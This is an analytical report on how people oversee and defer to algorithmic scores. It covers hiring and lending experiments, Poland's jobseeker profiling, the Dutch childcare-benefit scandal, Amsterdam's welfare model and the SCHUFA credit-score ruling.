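The Commission has described the result in two ways. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024), a post by the Commission team behind the study, reports that human overseers "largely ignored AI advice". EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports that overseers were as likely to follow an unfair AI as a fair one.

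Both descriptions are accurate, but the second omits how little people followed either AI. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two levels higher, the largest gap they saw, professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, the same result as following the AI in one decision out of ten and tossing a coin in the rest. The advice did have some effect, since a better grade raised an applicant's chances even after Gaudeul and colleagues allowed for the applicant's characteristics.

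The researchers told people with the generic AI that it could lead them to discriminate. The warning seems to have had little effect on their opinion of it, since they rated it no less fair than people with the fair AI rated theirs.

Ignoring the advice cost the professionals money. The table compares the applicants they chose with those the AI recommended and shows the difference as pay.

| Task and AI | Chosen applicants | Recommended applicants | Extra pay from always following the AI |
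|---|---|---|---|
| Lending, generic AI | 109.8 points repaid | 119.8 points repaid | €0.43 |
| Lending, fair AI | 107.2 points repaid | 114.9 points repaid | €0.33 |
| Hiring, generic AI | 59.9 sums | 64.8 sums | €0.84 |
| Hiring, fair AI | 59.9 sums | 61.2 sums | €0.22 |

Professionals without an AI did no better than chance at picking applicants. The professionals had no soft information to add, because the screen showed them only the facts that the models used. The previous section's advice about when to overrule a score implies that they should have deferred to it.

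The conference paper concludes that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. That fits the results, but the professionals had little reason to trust the AI. In later interviews, some complained that they had received no feedback on whether its recommendations or their own choices were right. They also stood to earn less than a euro by deferring to it.

The models were probably also less accurate than they looked. Gaudeul and colleagues report that the generic models classified about 92% of applicants correctly and the fair ones about 85%, when answering "no" every time would have been right for 70%. An accuracy of 92% is surprisingly high for predicting strangers' generosity from six simple facts. The researchers repeatedly trained the models on four-fifths of the applicants and tested them on the rest, but they had no separate group for a final test. They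 acknowledge that this may exaggerate how well the models would do with new applicants.

The professionals judged applicants from the same 528 people, so following the AI would have helped in the experiment. A bank that used such a model on new customers might benefit much less.

### Whose preferences decided

To measure discrimination, the researchers estimated how the differences between two applicants affected the choice between them:

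chance of choosing the first applicant = constant + a × gender + b × nationality + effects of education, age, income and interview score

The gender term is 1 if the first applicant is a woman and the second a man, −1 if it is the other way round, and 0 if they are the same sex. The nationality term is coded the same way for Italians and Germans. If the constant were 0.5 and a were 0.05, a woman would beat an otherwise identical man 55% of the time.

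Without an AI, the estimate of a was positive. Male and female professionals both tended to choose women, although 51% of them had said that they preferred men. This preference for women disappeared with the fair AI, so the reduction in gender bias that Gaudeul and colleagues report was the loss of an advantage for women. With the generic AI, the professionals tended to choose men.

The fair AI did not reduce nationality bias. Professionals without an AI favoured German applicants on average, although German professionals said they preferred Germans and Italian professionals said they preferred Italians. Professionals with the generic AI discriminated against Italian applicants.

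The researchers found that the generic AI's separate grades for nationality swayed people towards Germans, while its grades for gender had only a marginal effect. That is a reason for some caution about the switch from favouring women to favouring men.

The researchers also tested whether even a fair AI could make a prejudiced person discriminate more effectively. Suppose a woman would do work of quality 7 and a man would do work of quality 6, and an employer hires the man unless the woman is at least 2 points better. If an AI reports both figures correctly, the employer hires the man. Without the AI, the employer might misjudge them as 8 and 5 and hire the woman.

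The experiment found no sign of this. The professionals' own preferences influenced their choices about as much with the fair AI as with the generic AI or no AI. But the test was weak because the professionals barely used the AI, so it could hardly have sharpened their discrimination. An employer whose staff relied more on a fair AI might still have this problem.

The 13 professionals interviewed distinguished their own biases from those of their employer and of society. They saw themselves as representing the employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI. A reviewer with this attitude is unlikely to object to an AI that reproduces their employer's discriminatory practices.

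### Recommendations that favoured one race

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) studied hiring in the United States. They recruited 528 members of the public online to choose candidates for interviews in 16 occupations. Half were well-paid, high-status jobs such as construction manager, and half were low-paid jobs such as housekeeper.

Each participant saw a job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to choose three candidates. Two candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, depending on the version. Names and membership of student or ethnic associations indicated their race. The researchers wrote the work histories with ChatGPT and asked 40 other people to rate them, to find four of similar quality for each job. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified, and the AI never recommended him.

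Anyone who chose three of the four qualified candidates had to take two from one group and one from the other. The researchers recorded which group had the majority.

The AI was simulated, so the researchers could control its bias exactly. Participants first completed a list without its help. They then saw three more lists in random order, with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations. The neutral version recommended one candidate from each group, while the severe version recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The researchers set the moderate level by measuring how often three real language models preferred white candidates when ranking similar résumés. They also tested the same amount of bias in the opposite direction.

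| AI's recommendations | White majority chosen for high-status jobs | White majority chosen for low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately biased towards white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Severely biased towards white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Moderately biased towards the other group | 25% | 23% |
| Severely biased towards the other group | 9% | 14% |

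The differences between no advice and neutral advice were not statistically significant. With moderately biased advice, participants favoured white candidates at about the same rate as the AI did. They followed the AI whichever group it favoured, so they weren't simply using it as an excuse for a preference they already had.

The well-known figure of 90% comes from the severe version, which is more extreme than the bias the researchers measured in real models. It is the share of lists on which the favoured group had a majority, not the share of its members who were chosen. If white candidates have the majority on 90% of lists, each white candidate has a 95% chance of being among the three chosen and each of the others has a 55% chance, compared with 75% for everyone if the choices were neutral. The gap is large, but smaller than "90% of the time" might lead a reader to think.

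The attention check may have raised the results slightly. Wilson and colleagues discarded every list on which a participant had chosen the unqualified candidate, which removed 345 of 2,300. Someone who picked three of the five candidates at random would include him 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for someone who copied the AI's two recommendations and picked the third candidate at random. The check was therefore more likely to exclude careless people who ignored the AI than careless people who copied it. A separate error in some of the early recommendations reduced the total further, to 1,526.

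### Advice that breaks a tie

The main objection to treating these results as evidence of harmful deference is that the four qualified candidates were about equally good. Participants had to leave one of them out, with no strong reason to choose any particular one, and could use the AI's recommendation to break the tie. Following it did the imaginary employer no harm, and participants were paid $8.65 whatever they chose.

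Skitka's students could see from a reliable gauge that their computer was wrong. Wilson's participants had no such evidence, because no recommendation was wrong about any individual candidate. Wilson's experiment therefore can't show how often people would reject a better candidate because an AI preferred a worse one.

Participants would also have struggled to notice the bias. An unbiased AI that picked two of four equal candidates at random would choose two from the same group one time in three, so a person who saw it recommend two white men on a single list would have little reason to suspect discrimination. The researchers had told participants only that they wanted to know whether the AI's recommendations were similar to people's and made decisions more efficient.

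Following the advice still harms the candidates who miss out. Each decision may be defensible by itself, but if the AI breaks every tie in favour of the same group, many equally good candidates lose interviews because of their race. Such ties are probably common in real hiring, where a recruiter may have several suitable applicants for each interview, and the experiment is good evidence of what happens to them when the AI's advice is biased.

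Some participants did seem to discount bias they recognised. Those who later said the recommendations were unimportant changed their choices by an average of only 4 percentage points when the severe version matched familiar stereotypes, recommending white men for high-status jobs and the others for low-status jobs. When it reversed those stereotypes, their choices moved by 49 points, about as much as other participants' choices. The analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that people may resist a bias they expect better than one that is new to them.

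About half of the participants took an implicit association test before choosing. In this test, people sort words or pictures into categories as quickly as they can, and researchers use differences in speed to measure how closely a person associates, for example, white people with high status. Participants who took the test first chose candidates who went against the stereotype up to 13% more often. They favoured Black and Hispanic candidates more often for high-status jobs and Asian candidates less often for low-status jobs.

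The paper offers weak evidence for its suggestion that such tests could help people resist a biased AI. The order of the tasks affected choices differently in high-status and low-status jobs, but none of the comparisons between specific groups was statistically significant. The analysis also did not find that the test changed how strongly people responded to the AI. The test may simply have reminded people of racial stereotypes and led them to choose differently with or without advice. Their scores on the test did not predict their decisions.

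### When a better AI gets less attention

An earlier experiment, reported in Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested whether recruiters pay less attention when their AI is more accurate. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each, based only on the applicants' mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so he knew which judgments were correct.

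Recruiters worked with no AI or with one that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always. He told them how accurate their AI was and let them practise with feedback. They earned their usual hourly rate, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. They had to click a button to read each part of an application, so he could measure how much they read as well as how long they took.

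Recruiters whose AI was 75% accurate followed it less often than recruiters whose AI was 85% accurate, and they spent more time on each application. On average, they also made better decisions.

That last result depends on how one measures decision quality. When Dell'Acqua scored decisions only as right or wrong, the difference was not statistically significant. It was significant on a ten-point scale that also reflected confidence, so that a right answer scored higher if the recruiter was sure of it. Recruiters who had read the applications more closely may have been more confident without being right much more often.

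He explains the result with a model in which recruiters would rather avoid effort. Suppose a right decision is worth $1 to a recruiter, and reading an application closely always reveals the right answer but takes effort the recruiter values at 20 cents. With the 75% AI, reading is worth 80 cents after subtracting the effort, while copying the AI is worth 75 cents on average, so the recruiter reads and every decision is right. With the 85% AI, copying is worth 85 cents on average, so the recruiter copies. This leaves the recruiter 5 cents better off per application, but the employer is worse off because 15% of decisions are now wrong.

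If the employer paid $2 for each right decision, reading would be worth the effort with either AI. The same kind of conflict between employee and employer distorted some of the lending decisions, and better incentives might reduce it here too.

The argument depends on how accurate recruiters are when they read closely. If they were right only 90% of the time, close reading would earn them 70 cents, less than copying either AI. They would then copy whichever AI they had, and the more accurate one would give better results. In the experiment, recruiters did worse without an AI than with one, so their own reading was far from perfect.

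The recruiters whose AI was always right did best, even though they sometimes overruled it. More experienced recruiters were more independent of the AI, so they did better than their less experienced colleagues with the 75% accurate AI, which often needed correcting, but worse with the 85% accurate AI and the one that was always right.

This evidence doesn't justify buying a worse AI. Dell'Acqua suggests designing tools that keep people attentive, rather than simply making the tools less accurate. An employer should also compare any pairing of recruiter and AI with the better AI working alone. A recruiter who improves with the weaker AI but is still right less than 85% of the time is less accurate than the better AI alone.

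### Why the rates differ so much

The three experiments differed in several ways that could affect how much people deferred.

| | Gaudeul and colleagues | Wilson and colleagues | Dell'Acqua |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Personnel and banking professionals | Members of the public | Professional recruiters |
| What they knew about the AI | Whether it used gender and nationality | Nothing about its bias | How accurate it was |
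| Pay for good decisions | Yes, a few euros | No | Yes, up to $20 |
| Candidates | Differed in performance | About equally qualified | Differed in maths ability |
| Form of the advice | Grades for each characteristic and overall | Names of recommended candidates | A recommendation about each applicant |
| How far they followed it | About 55% for the strongest advice | Up to 90% for the most biased advice | More often when it was more accurate |

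The 55% and the 90% are roughly comparable, because someone who ignored the AI would have scored about 50% in either experiment. The gap is most likely due to the quality of the candidates. Wilson's participants had no good reason to disagree with the AI. The European professionals saw applicants who differed in education, income or interview score, and they had just stated which of these they cared about. Many of them probably chose by their own criteria, even though these turned out to be useless for predicting sums or repayments.

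Stating their preferences first may also have made the professionals more independent, but it did not produce the more appropriate reliance on AI that Ziadeh and Knoche report.

The warning about bias can't explain the low rate by itself, because professionals who heard that their AI was fair followed it no more often. The warning may still have had some effect, since without it professionals might have followed the generic AI more often than the fair one. Testing this would have required a fourth group who used the generic AI without a warning.

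The evidence on whether pay helps people use AI advice well is mixed. Wilson's participants had no financial reason to read the résumés carefully, which makes copying the AI more attractive. But the European professionals were paid for results and still lost money by rejecting advice they should have followed. They didn't know how accurate the AI was, while Dell'Acqua's recruiters did and adjusted to it. Paying for accuracy probably works better when people can tell how good the advice is.

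Professional experience probably matters less than the first two rows suggest. Dell'Acqua's recruiters were professionals too, and the accuracy of their AI still affected how often they followed it. Wilson's participants with hiring experience did not respond differently from the others, though few participants had much of it. The four-minute limit may have mattered more, since it left less than a minute for each of the five résumés.

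No single experiment varied all these conditions, so this ranking of causes is a judgement. A more direct test would give the same recruiters the same biased AI, with equally qualified candidates on some lists and a clearly better candidate from the disfavoured group on others. Recruiters who followed the AI only when the candidates were equally qualified would be using it to break ties, while those who also passed over the better candidate would be deferring to it against the evidence.

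### What human review does to a biased AI

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that human oversight did not prevent discrimination by the generic AI. They compared professionals who had the AI with professionals who had none, so their result shows that a biased AI can make human decisions more biased. An employer that already uses such an AI and is considering adding a human reviewer needs to compare the reviewer's decisions with those the AI would have made alone.

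By that standard, the professionals did better. The generic AI strongly favoured men, and they rarely followed it, so their choices almost certainly favoured men much less than its recommendations did. But they ignored most of its advice, good or bad, so they lost nearly all the benefit of its accuracy. Their preferences about nationality also affected the result.

Wilson's participants removed much less of the bias. When the AI favoured one group on every list for a high-status job, participants favoured that group on about 90% of the lists. When the AI was moderately biased, their choices were no less biased than its recommendations.

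A reviewer who handles one list at a time can't be expected to see such a pattern, but an employer can look for it by adding up the results. If the AI always favoured white candidates on 100 lists like Wilson's, and the reviewers went along with it 90% of the time, 190 of the 200 white candidates would get interviews, compared with 110 of the 200 others. Real candidates are not matched in this way, so the employer would also have to check whether differences in qualifications explained the gap.

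## Scores for jobseekers in Poland and benefit claimants in the Netherlands

People who depend on a public office usually can't go to a competitor, as a refused borrower sometimes can. If a score misjudges them, the official who checks it may be the only person able to correct the mistake. Clerks in Polish job centres could change the group that a computer program assigned to an unemployed person, but they almost never did. Dutch tax officials reviewed childcare-benefit applications that a model had flagged as risky, in years when their office was pushing thousands of families into debt. In both countries, the rules around the score caused much of the harm.

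### Three profiles for the unemployed

*Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) reports that fewer than 13% of registered unemployed people in Poland received help such as training or a subsidised job in 2011. About 90% of the unemployed belonged to groups with legal priority for this help, so local job centres largely chose who got it. The labour ministry had little direct authority over the job centres but could influence them through new laws and software. In 2014 it introduced a program that assigned each unemployed person to one of three profiles.

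| Profile | Intended for | What it allowed |
|---|---|---|
| I | People likely to find work with little help | Mainly job placement, with other help in justified cases |
| II | People who needed support | The full range of help, with penalties for failing to cooperate |
| III | People far from the labour market | A few special programmes, which many areas did not offer, and no duty to look for work |

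The program used the answers to 24 questions. The job centre's computer system already held eight of the answers, including age, sex and education. A clerk got the other 16 by interviewing the jobseeker and choosing the closest answers from a list. Each answer or combination of answers earned between 0 and 8 points, and more points meant worse prospects. The program added up the points on two scales, one for obstacles to finding a job and one for willingness to work, and multiplied the totals by coefficients. It then compared the result with fixed boundaries to recommend a profile.

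The ministry adjusted this scorecard-like formula until about 60% of people fell into profile II and 20% into each of the others. Nobody had fitted the points to records of who later found work. The ministry later changed the targets to 70% and 15% each, which it expected to affect the classification of more than a tenth of the unemployed. A person's profile therefore depended partly on how the ministry wanted to divide its budget.

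The actual shares were different again. An article published by the Berlin research institute HIIG gives 2% for profile I, 65% for profile II and 33% for profile III. Flaszyńska (2020), in *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej*, puts the average for profile II at about 80%.

Some of the scoring was also hard to defend because it gave credit for being willing to work illegally. One question asked what the person would do to improve their chances of finding work, and the ministry's handbook treated every answer except "I'm not prepared to do anything" as a sign of a good attitude. One of the options was to work without a contract, although Polish labour law requires a written one.

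### Few corrections as proof of accuracy

Most countries that profile the unemployed predict each person's chance of staying out of work for a long time. Their statisticians can then check the prediction against what happened. Poland instead tried to measure "employment potential", which nobody can observe directly, in the way that a psychologist measures intelligence.

Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) examined the ministry's statistical reports in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?*. They found that the ministry's scientific case for the program rested on Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that is high when people's answers to different questions rise and fall together. A questionnaire about height, arm length and shoe size would have a high alpha, but it would be little help in predicting who will find a job.

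The method also assumes that the hidden quality causes the answers. That makes sense for a maths test, because ability affects how many problems a pupil solves, but not for age or place of residence, because low employment potential doesn't make someone 55 or cause them to live in a village.

The ministry did not run a standard test of validity, which would have checked whether the scores were related to other measures as theory predicts. Instead, it took the absence of mass opposition from job-centre staff as a sign that the program worked. In one report, it suggested relying on the clerks' intuition and treating each correction as a sign of a wrong result. Clerks made very few corrections, but the ministry's own documents show it knew that they avoided making them, so the low number was poor evidence that they agreed with the results.

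Other offices could easily repeat this mistake. If an office relies on staff to catch a program's errors, and then cites the lack of corrections as proof that the program makes few, it has no independent check on the staff or the program.

### How often clerks changed the profile

The best-known figure for how often clerks changed a profile, 0.58%, comes from the labour ministry. According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues, ministry data show that clerks accepted 99.4% of profiles in the first half-year. More than half of the clerks (51.7%) changed none, and in 32% of job centres nobody changed any. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article by Jędrzej Niklas, gives the rate as just under 1 in 100 and correctly attributes it to early statistics.

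The rate later rose but stayed low. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur put it below 4%, citing Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (2022). So "well under 1%" is right for the first months but may be too low for the whole five years.

Clerks had practical reasons to accept the result. They had to enter a justification only if they changed a profile. AlgorithmWatch reports that most lacked the time to consider each case in detail, and that they feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned a change. According to the OECD, Polish job centres had 95 clients for each employee and 863 for each careers adviser in 2014.

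The ministry had also introduced the program partly to limit the clerks' discretion. According to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, policy-makers contrasted the program's "objective" numbers with the "subjective" assessments of frontline staff. A clerk who had heard this might reasonably doubt that the ministry wanted many corrections. But the ministry later added a list of standard justifications to make corrections easier, which suggests that it recognised the problem.

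### What a low override rate can hide

If clerks change 6 of 1,000 profiles, the override rate is 0.6%. The rate is the same whether they thought only those 6 were wrong, and so never deferred against their own judgement, or thought 100 were wrong and accepted 94 of them anyway. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to find out how often clerks disagreed with the program but left its result unchanged.

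In a 2019 survey, Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues asked staff who did the profiling, one from each of 190 job centres, what clerks did when a result seemed wrong.

| What the clerk did when a result seemed wrong | Share of clerks |
|---|---|
| Never corrected it | 9% |
| Usually left it | 24% |
| Corrected it about half the time | 9% |
| Usually corrected it | 40% |
| Always corrected it | 18% |

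A third of the clerks usually or always accepted results they thought were wrong. This is direct evidence of deference, and trust in the program can't explain it.

The survey also allows a rough estimate of how often the clerks disagreed with the results. If "usually" means three times in four, they corrected about 58% of the results that seemed wrong to them. With an override rate of at most 4%, they would have thought at most about 7% of all results were wrong, and let up to 3% of all results stand despite thinking them wrong. On these figures, clerks who accepted a result mostly agreed with it, or at least had no definite objection. The estimate depends on the clerks' memories and honesty, and assumes they all handled the same number of cases.

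A clerk with too little time to think about a case may also never form an opinion to suppress. This kind of deference would not appear in the survey, because no result "seems wrong" to someone who hasn't considered it. The students in Skitka's flight simulator mostly made a similar mistake when they didn't look at the gauges.

Clerks could also get the profile they wanted without overriding the program. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur report that some influenced the result through the answers they entered. For example, a clerk might think a woman needs a training course, which profile III would rule out. The clerk could override the program and explain why, or could record the woman's main obstacle to finding work as one that earns fewer points. In the second case, the official record would show that the clerk accepted the program's result, although the clerk had chosen it.

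The interview gave clerks many chances to do this, even when they didn't mean to steer the result. In the survey, 82% said they reworded the questions in at least half of their interviews, and 61% said that at least half the time they encountered situations the listed answers didn't cover. The list of obstacles, for example, had no entry for homelessness or a criminal record, and no "other" option. A clerk who had to pick the nearest answer helped determine the score, so their later agreement with it was hardly an independent check.

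Jobseekers adapted too. Flaszyńska writes that the questionnaire eventually circulated on the internet, and that some people answered so as to be put in profile III, where the job centre would leave them alone. Many had registered mainly to get free public health insurance, the main reason given by 41% of new registrants in the first half of 2019. Profile III, which the ministry had designed for the most disadvantaged, was the most convenient profile for people who already had undeclared work.

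In the ministry's 2016 survey of 327 job centres, about 45% said that profiling did not help them direct assistance better, and 80% wanted the rules changed. Their main complaint was about the lists of help permitted for each profile, which nearly 88% considered inappropriate. A clerk could agree that someone was far from the labour market but still object that the law then offered that person almost no help.

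This evidence doesn't show whether the clerks should have overridden the program more often. Nobody compared the clerks' judgements with the program's assessments of the same people, and later employment would have been a biased test because the profile affected the help a person got. Poland's Supreme Audit Office concluded that the lack of support for people in profile III had helped to prolong their unemployment. Their continued unemployment would then have seemed to confirm the score, much as a high interest rate can cause the default that a credit score predicted.

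*How Context Matters*, a later study of the Polish system, argues that research on human oversight focuses too much on the limits of people's thinking. It identifies the policy, the organisation, the clerks' professional role and the technology as other influences on what clerks did. The Polish evidence supports this, because training clerks to recognise automation bias would not have given them more time or changed the rule that they had to justify a decision only when it differed from the program's.

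### How profiling ended

The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, asked the ministry for the algorithm in 2015. The ministry refused, arguing that people would manipulate their answers. The foundation won in court in April 2016 and published the questions and scoring rules. AlgorithmWatch reports that the audit office later criticised the system as ineffective and potentially discriminatory. Single mothers, people with disabilities and rural residents were more likely to end up in profile III.

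The national ombudsman took the scheme to Poland's constitutional court, which ruled unanimously in *Wyrok z dnia 6 czerwca 2018 r* (Trybunał Konstytucyjny, 2018). The court objected that a ministerial regulation, rather than an act of parliament, set out which personal data the program could use. The ombudsman had also challenged the absence of a separate right to appeal against a profile, but the court upheld this. It did not find that the program was inaccurate or that clerks relied on it too much.

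Parliament abolished profiling in April 2019, and job centres stopped assigning profiles on 15 June. The largest change was that a person's score no longer determined what help they could get. Job centres can now offer any unemployed person any kind of help that the law provides. Flaszyńska reports that the questionnaire remained as an optional interview aid, with new questions and space for written answers. The two scales were still calculated in the same way, but clerks no longer had to produce a score.

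### The Dutch childcare-benefit model

Dutch parents can claim a benefit that covers part of the cost of registered childcare. The tax authority pays it in advance and settles the final amount later. In 2013, politicians demanded tougher checks after the press reported that a gang had brought Bulgarians to the Netherlands to claim benefits and leave. The same year, the authority began using a risk classification model to score each application. The model was trained on past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect, and officials reviewed the highest-scoring new ones by hand.

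The Dutch Data Protection Authority reported in July 2020 that one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. The tax authority had dropped the indicator in October 2018. In 2021 the regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million for using it and for two other misuses of nationality data.

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines*, published in 2021, reports that the officials who reviewed these files received no information about why the model had given the files a high score. Without a specific reason to check, such as a missing contract they could ask for, officials have to search for something wrong and may start to treat the score itself as grounds for suspicion. Wang and colleagues' lending experiment suggests that reasons would have helped, because evaluators who saw reasons overrode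 the algorithm more selectively.

It is still unclear how much the officials deferred to the flags. A flag sent a file for review but was not a finding that the parents had committed fraud. The inquiries did not test how officials would have judged the same files without the flag.

### Why small mistakes became large debts

The recovery rules determined what happened after the review. Parents had to pay part of the childcare costs themselves. If they couldn't prove that they had paid their full share, the tax authority often demanded the entire year's benefit back.

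Suppose a family has childcare costs of €10,000, of which the benefit covers €9,000, but the parents can document payments of only €9,600. Under a proportional rule, they would have to repay 4% of the benefit, or €360. Under the all-or-nothing rule, they would have to repay the full €9,000. Over several years, such demands could reach tens of thousands of euros. The authority also refused ordinary payment plans to parents whom it accused of intent or gross negligence, often on thin evidence.

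Many families fell into poverty, and some lost their homes. In its December 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), a parliamentary committee concluded that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. The committee blamed parliament and the administrative courts as well as the tax authority. The country's highest administrative court had upheld the all-or-nothing approach for years and abandoned it only in October 2019. The government resigned in January 2021, and tens of thousands of parents have since qualified for compensation.

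Officials caused harm by acting on their own suspicions, without using the model. A special anti-fraud team investigated childminding agencies and treated the parents who used them as suspects. In the case that first drew public attention, the authority stopped the benefits of more than 200 families who used the same agency, before establishing whether each family had done anything wrong. An official advisory committee led by the former minister Piet Hein Donner later described the authority's treatment of such groups as institutional bias. The data protection regulator also found that officials had searched for applicants by nationality when they suspected organised fraud. A model with no nationality indicator would not have prevented these decisions.

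The dates are another reason not to blame the model for everything. The compensation scheme covers benefit years from 2005, eight years before the authority introduced the model, so harsh recovery was possible without it.

The model's main effect was on which families faced that risk. In a hypothetical example, 5% of 10,000 Dutch parents and 5% of 10,000 foreign parents have made a small mistake in their paperwork. If officials review 400 Dutch files and 800 foreign files, and the model is no better than chance at finding mistakes, 20 Dutch families and 40 foreign families will face a ruinous demand. Reviewing 600 files from each group would ruin the same number of families, but split them evenly between the groups. Under a proportional recovery rule, the checks would still be unequal, but each demand would fall to a few hundred euros.

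The model and the officials could also reinforce each other. If officials looked harder for mistakes in foreign parents' files, they would have found more. A model trained on those results would then have sent officials more of these files, even if foreign parents made no more mistakes than anyone else.

### Following advice when it fits a stereotype

Officials can add their own bias when they decide which flags to believe. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc use the term "selective adherence" for the tendency to follow advice about someone more readily when it matches a stereotype about that person's group. Their 2023 paper, *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, reports three Dutch experiments that tested for selective adherence and automation bias.

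| Experiment | Participants | Automation bias | Selective adherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 605 | Not found | Not tested |
| 2 | 904 | Not found | Found |
| 3 | 1,345 civil servants | Not found | Not found |

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for automation bias by giving participants a prediction that conflicted with warning signs from another source. Some participants believed that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Those who believed it came from an algorithm were no more likely to follow it than those who believed it came from an expert.

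This is a narrower test than the one in Skitka's simulator. If 60% of people followed a wrong prediction from the algorithm and 60% followed the same prediction from an expert, the comparison would show no automation bias, even though most of the decisions were wrong. The results are evidence against a special trust in computers, but they don't show whether officials follow advice too readily in general.

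In the second experiment, people followed the advice more often when it fitted a stereotype about an ethnic group, again whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. This could undermine human review even when the model is unbiased. Suppose a model wrongly flags 100 Dutch parents and 100 foreign parents. If reviewers uphold the flags on 30 of the Dutch parents and 50 of the foreign parents, they remove most of the errors but introduce a bias that the model didn't have.

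The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the childcare-benefit scandal, which had broken shortly before, had made them more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the researchers had not tested civil servants before the scandal. Civil servants may also differ from the earlier participants in other ways, or may have guessed what the researchers were looking for. The finding in the second experiment could also be due to chance. One positive and one negative result justify checking for selective adherence in a real office, but do not show how common it is.

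### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam tried to build a better system for its own welfare office with Smart Check, a model that scored applications for social assistance and flagged some for further investigation. An employee then checked each flagged application. According to the city's entry in the Dutch government's public register of algorithms, the model used 15 data points and learned from historical data. The city also analysed it for bias based on characteristics such as age, nationality and country of birth.

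These safeguards addressed several of the Dutch tax authority's failures. Outsiders knew that the model existed and roughly how it worked, and the city tested it for discrimination before using it. When the tests showed bias, the city revised the model, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's summary of an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw.

The city then piloted the model on real applications in 2023 to see whether it worked better for residents than the existing method and whether it treated groups equally. Some biases remained, including one against women. The city concluded that the system was still neither fair nor effective, and dropped the project. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo and Geiger, 2025) brought the story to international attention in June 2025.

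A model can pass a fairness test on old files and fail on new ones because the applicants have changed, or because the old test included too few people from some groups to be reliable. The old files also have selection bias, since they cover mainly people whom earlier caseworkers chose to investigate. A correction that balances those records may not balance the errors among all applicants.

Equal treatment also has more than one reasonable definition, and a model often can't satisfy them all. In an invented example, groups A and B each have 100 applicants, and 20 applications in group A and 10 in group B contain a serious error. In both groups, the model catches 80% of the faulty applications and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones.

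| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty applications flagged | 16 | 8 |
| Sound applications flagged | 8 | 9 |
| All applications flagged | 24 | 17 |
| Share of flags that were right | 67% | 47% |

An honest applicant has the same 10% chance of being flagged in either group. But the model flags group A more often overall, and more than half of its flags in group B are wrong. If the city changed the model to flag both groups equally often, honest applicants in one group would be more likely to be flagged than those in the other. Choosing between these measures is a political decision that would still have to be made with better data.

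A caseworker who clears an innocent applicant corrects the model's mistake, but the applicant has still been investigated, so the city was right to count wrongful flags as harms, as well as wrongful refusals. It also needed to compare the wrongful flags with the mistakes its caseworkers made without the model, because dropping a biased model returns the decisions to people who may also be biased.

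In response to a public records request, the city later gave the reporters several versions of the model and data on how it had scored real applicants. People outside the welfare office could then examine the results. Poland's labour ministry had released its scoring rules only after losing in court.

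## SCHUFA: when a score counts as the decision

In Germany, as in Poland, people had to go to court to learn how an institution had scored them. A lender refused a loan to one of them, a woman called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, the country's best-known credit bureau. In her case, the EU's highest court ruled that a bureau's score can itself be the decision if the lender relies on it strongly enough. German judges now have to determine how far lenders defer to scores, because the rights of the person refused can depend on this.

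### From a refused loan to the Court of Justice

SCHUFA is a private company that sells forecasts of whether people will pay their bills. It has files on about 68 million people, nearly all adults in Germany, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations.

OQ asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, according to the judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union in *OQ v Land Hessen* (7 December 2023). It refused to disclose which facts it had used and how much each one counted, because it regarded these as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

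The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint in June 2020. OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice how to read Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court treats this as a general ban, so people don't have to invoke it themselves. Such a decision is allowed only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person must at least be able to have a human intervene, give their side and contest the result.

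The article therefore applies only if there is a decision, the decision is solely automated, and its effects are significant. In OQ's case, neither company's actions seemed to meet all three conditions. SCHUFA's computer had produced a score but had not refused her application, while the lender had refused it but may have had an employee look at it.

The Court applied all three conditions to the score instead of the loan refusal. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness, and SCHUFA made that calculation automatically. For the third condition, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden judges' finding that an insufficient score leads a bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". It concluded that producing a score is an automated decision when the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract.

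The practical reason for this reading was to close a gap in the law. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to provide that information. The lender might have to, but generally couldn't, because SCHUFA didn't tell it how the score was calculated.

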